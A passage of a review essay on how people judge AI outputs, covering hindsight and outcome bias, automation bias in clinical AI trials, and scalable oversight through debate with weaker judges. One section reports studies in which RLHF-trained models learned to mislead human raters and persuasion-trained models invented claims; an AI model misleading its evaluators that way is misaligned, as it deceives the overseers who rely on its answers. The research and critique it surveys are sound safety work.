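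Munnich and colleagues gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students short descriptions of four studies, such as one on television and language delay in children. Some participants did not know the result, some did, and some also received an explanation of it. Knowing a study's result had no consistent effect on how likely participants thought that result was to repeat.

Two features of the procedure may have hidden the bias. Before giving a rating, everyone had to explain how the study could have come out differently, which Munnich and colleagues suspect corrected the bias. The group that did not know the result also had to explain why that result might occur, and explaining a result tends to make it seem more likely. Both tasks would have brought the groups' ratings closer together, but the experiment had no group that skipped them, so the size of their effect is unknown.

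Munnich and colleagues also found that people who were more surprised by a result usually thought it less likely to replicate. The correlation was between −0.17 and −0.52 in seven of eight comparisons. Their doubt was justified, since more surprising findings replicated less often in the Open Science Collaboration's project. Hindsight makes a result feel less surprising, which removes a useful sign that it may not replicate.

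### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment on outcome bias, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain, and his doctor chose a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

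Each student rated both versions, some distance apart, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version. This design is also closer to real evaluation, because a reviewer normally sees only the outcome that occurred. Participants first had to answer questions to show they knew the 8% figure. They rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was large when the doctor had decided (*d* = 1.10) and somewhat smaller when the patient had (*d* = 0.77).

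On this scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and 1 means that the opposite choice would also have been reasonable. People who knew of the death were therefore less sure that the decision was right than people who knew of the success, but they weren't convinced that it was wrong. Everyone who rated the decision knew how it ended, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the rating or failure lowered it.

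The evidence that people judge decisions by their outcomes against their own principles rests on small groups. Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. In the larger study, most people said outcomes should count, but the 44 who disagreed still rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher. Much of the larger effect may come from people who think a good decision is one that works out, which is the second of the four claims a person can make by calling something "right".

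Another objection is that a death may suggest the doctor overlooked something. To rule that out, Baron and Hershey described bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, whose result no skill could predict. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the safe choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received the same $200 either way.

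Experts also let a known result affect how they judge a decision. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains why this concerned American anaesthetists. They were studying insurance claims to find the causes of accidents, and they relied on reviewers' opinions about whether the care had been adequate. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 of these cases and wrote a second version of each that changed only the harm, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent injuries temporary.

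A group of 112 practising anaesthetists rated the cases without knowing the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. Whether the injury was temporary or permanent made a significant difference to the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases.

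The anaesthetists had more reason than Baron and Hershey's students to let the outcome influence their judgment, because a case summary leaves things out and a severe injury might indicate a mistake that the summary doesn't mention. But half of the injuries were invented, so any such inference from those injuries was wrong. If a hospital had asked these specialists whether an AI system's advice was sound, their answers would probably have depended heavily on how the patient fared.

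All the decision makers in these experiments were human. The hindsight results should still apply fairly directly to AI, because participants misjudged how likely an event had been, and that task is much the same whether a person or a program caused the event. The outcome bias results are harder to apply. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the doctor or gambler knew, but a Go commentator doesn't know what AlphaGo calculated. A win is therefore some legitimate evidence that the program calculated something the commentator missed. But a commentator who can't work out whether a move is sound also has little else to judge it by, so the result may sway the verdict too much. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, so the effect sizes they measured aren't reliable estimates for AI.

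### How surprise changes hindsight

Psychologists disagree about whether people show more hindsight bias after a surprising outcome. Fischhoff's data suggest that they do. For a passage about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, students who had read no ending gave the true one an 11% chance, and those who had read it gave it 31%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. For an ending that started at 44%, the estimate rose only to 51%. Across all 24 endings, the odds tended to rise more for endings that had seemed less likely.

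Part of this pattern may be due to chance. The groups had about 20 people each, so some endings will have received too low a starting estimate by chance. Those endings would look unlikely, and their odds would appear to rise sharply when a different group rated them.

Later researchers disagreed about how surprise affects hindsight bias. Müller and Stahlberg argued in *The role of surprise in hindsight bias* (2007) that people who feel astonished by a result infer that they can't have expected it, which weakens the bias or even reverses it, so that the result seems less foreseeable than it was. Ash argued in *Surprise, memory, and retrospective judgment making* (2009) that surprise increases the bias, because a result that contradicts expectations makes people rebuild their understanding of what led up to it, and they then have trouble recovering the old one. On this account, an expected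 result requires no rebuilding and so causes little bias.

Pezzo's *Surprise, defence, or making sense* (2003) offers a way to reconcile these views by separating people's initial surprise from the surprise that remains after they have thought about the result. Surprise makes people look for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the result comes to seem foreseeable. If they don't, they stay surprised and show little bias or the reverse of it.

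An experiment by Wasserman and colleagues in 1991 fits this account. People who read that a chance event had decided a battle showed no hindsight bias about the outcome. The chance event explained the result, but nobody could have used it to predict the winner beforehand.

If Pezzo is right, two experts can make opposite mistakes about the same output. A Go professional who has heard a convincing explanation of move 37 may think any strong player should have considered it, while a colleague who still finds it baffling may think nobody could have, even though DeepMind's program found it by searching. The evaluator therefore needs to know what both experts said about the move before anyone explained it.

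### Explaining a claim makes people believe it

People also come to see an outcome as more likely after explaining it, even when they learn it was invented. In *Social explanation and social expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain something the patient had supposedly done later, such as committing suicide or running for political office. The researchers then revealed that they had made the event up and knew nothing about the patient's later life. People who had explained an event still considered it more likely than people who had not. This also happened when participants knew from the start that the event was imaginary.

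The experiment tests rationalization directly, because the participants never received any evidence for the event and only explaining it could have changed their minds. Someone asked to explain why an AI system's diagnosis is correct will tend to become more confident in it, whether or not it is.

Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues had people explain data showing either that taking risks makes someone a better firefighter or that it makes them a worse one. Participants still believed the conclusion they had explained after learning that the data were fake. An evaluator who has written a page on why a proof works may likewise keep some confidence in the theorem after someone finds an error in the proof.

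Explanations supplied by others have a similar effect. In 1995, Wong gave people 12 findings about teaching methods, some real and some reversed. Adding an explanation made the findings seem more obvious. In 2011, Maguire and colleagues tested everyday surprises, such as a person oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who were given a plausible reason, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than people who had to think of their own. AI systems that write a justification for every answer could have the same effect on people who judge their outputs.

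Koehler's review, *Explanation, imagination, and confidence in judgment* (1991), accounts for these results by proposing that people have to treat something as true temporarily to explain or imagine it. They then notice the facts that fit, interpret unclear facts to match, and don't fully return to a neutral position when they judge whether it is true. This suggests that asking reviewers for a verdict before an explanation would be an easy precaution.

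### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias seems to do very little. In a later study, *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff found that neither urging people to take care nor warning them about hindsight had any appreciable effect. Similarly, in his earlier study, asking people to ignore the ending reduced the average distortion only from 10.8 points to 9.2.

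Writing down a forecast gives more protection, but only if somebody rereads it afterwards. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened.

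Many events that these people had originally called very unlikely did occur, but from memory they reported almost no such cases. An evaluator who relies on experts' memories will therefore undercount surprising outputs that proved right, and may not realise that an output was surprising. People misremembered their forecasts even though they had made them themselves, but their written answers let the researchers measure the error exactly.

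This helps explain a recent finding about preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions and plans before collecting data. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues found that preregistration was unrelated to hindsight bias. They asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed, according to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. The correlation between their answers and having preregistered was −0.01, and with a sample of that size, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 in either direction is unlikely.

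The study doesn't test whether a record can correct a false claim about what someone predicted, because the presenters chose whether to preregister and were asked how they felt about their results. It does suggest that merely registering a prediction won't make its author more modest. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* that preregistration became established without evidence that it prevents bias.

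A written record also has an advantage over trying to restore people's earlier state of mind, because some hindsight bias accompanies real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people estimated the values of objects and then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their old estimates shifted towards the truth, and their estimates for new objects improved. With a record, people can keep what they have learned and still check what they thought before.

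Asking people to explain the opposite result reduces hindsight bias more than a warning does. When Slovic and Fischhoff had people who knew an experiment's result explain how it could have gone the other way, the bias became smaller but did not disappear. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna and colleagues, which also used the war with the Gurkhas, people who listed two thoughts about a different ending considered that ending more likely, but people who had to list ten considered it less likely. They apparently struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was implausible.

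A reviewer of an AI system's hypothesis should therefore look for only the two best reasons it might be wrong. A form with space for ten objections could make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. The method works least well for reviewers who understand the subject least, since they will struggle to think of even two.

Drawing attention to the decision maker's reasoning may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people relied less on the outcome if they had first considered what the decision maker intended. This approach is of little use for judging a program like AlphaGo, which gave no reasons for its moves.

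The surest way to keep a result from influencing reviewers is to hide it until they have given their verdicts. The differences between groups in these experiments measure how much hiding the result would change verdicts. For the anaesthetists in Caplan and colleagues' study, the change could be as much as 30 percentage points. Hiding the result is often impractical after a famous success, because every qualified reviewer has heard about it.

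An evaluator can avoid this problem by using less famous examples. For instance, a Go federation could test whether an engine's strange moves are good by collecting 50 of them from games that nobody has discussed, including games the engine lost, and stopping each record at the move. Professionals would rate the moves and write down their reasons before seeing how the games ended. If they changed a rating after seeing the result, they would have to point to something in the later moves that justified the change, and the federation could compare the new rating with the original.

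## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Reviewers who don't know how a case turned out usually still see the AI system's answer, and that can sway them too. To measure how much, researchers give people AI advice that is secretly wrong in some cases, then compare their accuracy with that of people who judge the cases without advice. In many of these experiments, participants first answer alone, then see the advice and may change their answer.

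The informative cases are those in which only the participant or only the AI is right. Keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right is a false rejection, and giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one is a false acceptance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues used this design with 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64%) where they had been wrong and it was right, and rejected it in 31 of the 48 (65%) where they had been right and it was wrong.

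The two rates are almost equal, but the physicians lost 61 correct answers by ignoring right advice and only 17 by following wrong advice. The same counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. The 17 false acceptances are 35% of the 48 chances to make one but only 2% of all 736 decisions, so rates of automation bias can be compared across studies only if they use the same denominator.

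### Wrong advice that doctors followed

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

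| Radiologists' experience | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the radiologists had advice in both columns. Correct suggestions probably helped some of them, so the drop overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with no advice.

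*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings made with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless blood vessel as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the false marks may still have had a small effect on the experienced readers.

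AI errors can still mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

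If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those, or roughly 57%. Unaided physicians might also have scored 57% on them, in which case the errors only deprived the physicians of good advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the errors lowered scores by 18 points. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

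Doctors may also arrive at the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had an AI assistant make suggestions in all 260 consultations but hid them in some. When the assistant was wrong, the 13 family doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and more than two-thirds of these shared errors would probably have happened anyway. Seeing the suggestions also made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis in their top three (74.6% against 62.3%). One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

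In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

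The traffic light gives physicians a second opinion from other models on each case, not just a reminder to be careful. That helps when those models recognise a planted error. But if ChatGPT made a correct diagnosis that other models and most doctors would think unlikely, the light might turn red and lead physicians to reject it, which the trial didn't test.

People can also see that advice is wrong and follow it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees classified the images correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the AI's estimate. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations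 less than right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones. Asking reviewers only whether they trust an answer could therefore underestimate how often they will act on a wrong one.

### Right advice that doctors ignored

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability that chest X-rays showed particular abnormalities. The radiologists worked with or without an AI system's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

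The average combined two opposite effects. The AI helped the radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, who could themselves be wrong. The main results held under several other standards, but these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

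Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their minds in Küper and colleagues' 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The researchers told 223 dermatologists that an AI system was about 80% accurate, then had them judge 24 skin lesions before and after seeing its advice. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. They resisted wrong advice in 86% of the cases where they had been right, but took right advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong. They gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 82 times and stayed wrong despite right advice 1,245 times.

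The scoring makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. They rated each lesion from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion changed their mind a great deal but still counted as having ignored the advice.

A fairer measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

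Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The dermatologists averaged about 0.1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically score about 0.3, although 0.5 is generally reasonable for well-intentioned, independent advice. So the dermatologists discounted the AI's advice heavily, even by a measure that counts small changes.

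In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI system in 499 assessments of ear images. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time. In the 104 where they rejected it, they were right 32% of the time.

Access to a good adviser may also help very little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The benefit may have been small partly because physicians discounted the model's advice, but they might also have asked it poor questions and so never seen its best answers.

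Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people show less aversion if they have some control over the algorithm or see that it can learn. Other experiments have found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation, particularly among non-experts.

First impressions may therefore help explain why the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed so much wrong advice while the dermatologists in Küper's followed so little. The AI's first ten suggestions to the radiologists were all correct, while the dermatologists knew from the start that the AI was wrong about one time in five. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

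### How one person can trust AI too much and too little

Agarwal and colleagues found a pattern that produces both errors. They compared the radiologists' estimates with the odds rule for combining evidence, using this model:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)<sup>b</sup> × (radiologist's own odds)<sup>d</sup>

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. If radiologists reasoned correctly, b and d would both equal 1, and they would count only what the AI adds to their own observations. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

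Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction that is ten times as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. With the estimated values of b and d, the probability rises only to about 35%.

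Now suppose the AI's prediction depends entirely on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The estimate should then stay at 20%, but the model still predicts a rise to 35%. The radiologist therefore gives too little weight to AI predictions based on new evidence and too much to those based on evidence already considered.

Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not, by itself, make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without AI. Decisions can get worse when radiologists treat evidence they share with the AI as new information, which fits the finding that uncertain AI predictions reduced accuracy. The researchers conclude that hospitals should usually leave a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. AI findings that surprise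 specialists may be especially likely to depend on something the specialists haven't noticed. If so, the tendency to give the AI too little weight would lead specialists to discount these findings too much. The experiment did not analyze such findings separately.

Some traits mainly change how readily people accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its right and wrong advice, while more experienced dermatologists accepted less of both. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also reports that experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often.

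A trial that counts only false acceptances can therefore overstate the benefit of experience. In the study of ear images, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. When professors rejected it, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases (42%). This sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it provides no evidence that professors could safely trust their own rejections.

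Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system. Wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts who had been confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were confident during the assisted round relied on it more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

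How well people know their own limits may better predict who benefits from AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI, while experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict gains. People who know which kinds of cases they get wrong can accept advice on those and resist it on others.

### What explanations do to verdicts

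An explanation could help people find a mistake or make them more willing to accept any answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One had no AI, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

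Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time if they saw a list, about 30% if they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% if they saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning was therefore no better than a diagnosis alone at helping them reject errors. It seems to have helped mainly by making them accept more right answers. They followed 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only a diagnosis.

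Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could account for much of the 7.2 points. The reasoning group kept its advantage after an adjustment for this, but the advantage was not statistically significant in cases where all three versions of the AI's answer were equally right or wrong.

Citations can raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources supported CORA's answer. When physicians saw no support, they accepted 34% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they accepted 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. By the odds rule, a physician's decision to switch to CORA's answer multiplied the odds that it was right by about 4 (34 ÷ 8) when the physician saw no support. When the physician saw support, it multiplied them by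 only 1.2 (77 ÷ 65), so agreement was almost no evidence that the AI was right.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. Trusting a supportive citation was also sensible on average, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others.

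*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can look at the fracture an explanation points to, but a Go player who is told that a move has "good influence" has nothing definite to check.

Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but did not make the answers more accurate. Fluent writing may have the same effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency makes doctors follow more wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

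Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, and helped little afterwards. Deciding first may therefore prevent false acceptances but cause more false rejections. It is more useful for checking an unreliable system than for learning from one that usually outperforms the reviewer.

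### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers often train language models to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss errors, this can reward answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judged a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems from before and after this training. The training made the model better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the research programme MATS, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

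Later work has weakened that evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They pointed out that the training reward in the programming task depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, so a model could earn it with a faulty program.

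Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and other experiments support that claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% but also increased misleading language. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. After 100 training steps against a stubborn listener, the models invented more than six claims per game, up from about one.

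These two studies show that rewarding approval or persuasion can make a model less truthful. Wen and colleagues claimed that people also become worse at detecting such a model's errors, but neither study measures how much worse, so the size of that effect is still unknown. Evaluators should still be careful about relying on how convincing an answer seems if the developer trained the model to convince people like them.

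### A trial of answers that are surprising and right

Few of these trials use outputs that are both surprising and correct. Researchers usually plant errors among ordinary recommendations, and the correct recommendations are often what a good specialist would have said. Participants reject some correct advice, but advice that one doctor rejects isn't surprising if most colleagues would have accepted it. The trials therefore can't show how often experts would reject a correct answer that conflicts with what nearly all of them believe.

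Researchers could begin with AI answers that have already been checked against a reliable reference standard, such as moves in solved Go endgames or marks on old mammograms from women whose later health is known. A separate group of specialists, who don't know which answers were right, would estimate how likely each one was to be right. The researchers would keep only answers given less than a 10% chance, then pick equal numbers of right and wrong ones with similar estimates, so that participants couldn't do well just by accepting the less strange answers.

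The researchers would randomly assign new specialists to judge the cases without AI, with the AI's answer alone, or with its answer and an explanation. The AI would get the same instructions for explaining right and wrong answers. The researchers would mix ordinary answers with the surprising ones to keep participants from becoming suspicious of everything. Nobody would learn the results until the end.

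The trial would need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. The share of accepted answers that are right would be misleading on its own, because half of the trial's surprising answers are right, and in practice the proportion may be far lower.

If the base rate is low, the trial would also take a lot of work to prepare. If 5% of surprising answers are right, the researchers would have to determine whether each of about 1,000 answers was right to find 50 that were. With mammograms, this could take years of follow-up, so Go endgames would be a more practical place to start.

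## Tests of ways to judge answers beyond the judge's own ability

Suppose an AI system proposes a way to run a country's electricity grid that no engineer would have thought of. There is no known solution to compare it with and no spare grid to try it on, and testing it on the real grid isn't safe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a strategy people can't understand may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the scoring goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. Overseers can't count on being able to tell which.

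Automating the judgment can introduce correlated errors. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to these errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge answers beyond their own ability. Researchers can test these methods only on questions that somebody can already answer, because otherwise they couldn't score the verdicts. So they choose a judge who knows less than the AI system and hide the answer from the judge. A method that works in these tests might still fail on answers that nobody could judge unaided.

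### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue in writing for opposing answers to a question. They take turns in rounds, and each can respond to the other's earlier points. A weaker judge then picks an answer, and in training the winning model earns a reward. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the model defending the truth should usually win.

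Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see the whole problem, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the gain with hidden texts came from debaters supplying evidence, not from better checking. The engineers judging the grid plan would see the whole plan, so Kenton's experiments are closer to their situation.

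Many earlier experiments also handicapped consultancy by making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the strong model argue for its own solution. The debate version added a critic, running the same model, which agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

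| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

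For the three pairs that gained, debate reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. If 5% of surprising outputs are right and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones, cutting its false acceptance rate from 20% to 11% would raise the share of accepted outputs that are right from 19% to 30%.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic present. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models.

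A simpler method did as well as full debate. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the solution and one critique. On the pairs that had gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as in full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

### Debates judged by people and by AI systems

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the subject. The share of judges who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Under consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

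The final accuracy is still low, since a coin toss would score 50%. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 people who answered correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that final accuracy after debate could be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than after consultancy to 24 points higher. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, which left it more room to improve.

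Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an overseer who relied on them alone would have to leave most cases undecided.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

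Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Such a judge resembles an expert who is wrongly convinced that a surprising output is a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to only 20%. An instructed belief may be harder to change than an expert's own, so these figures may exaggerate the problem.

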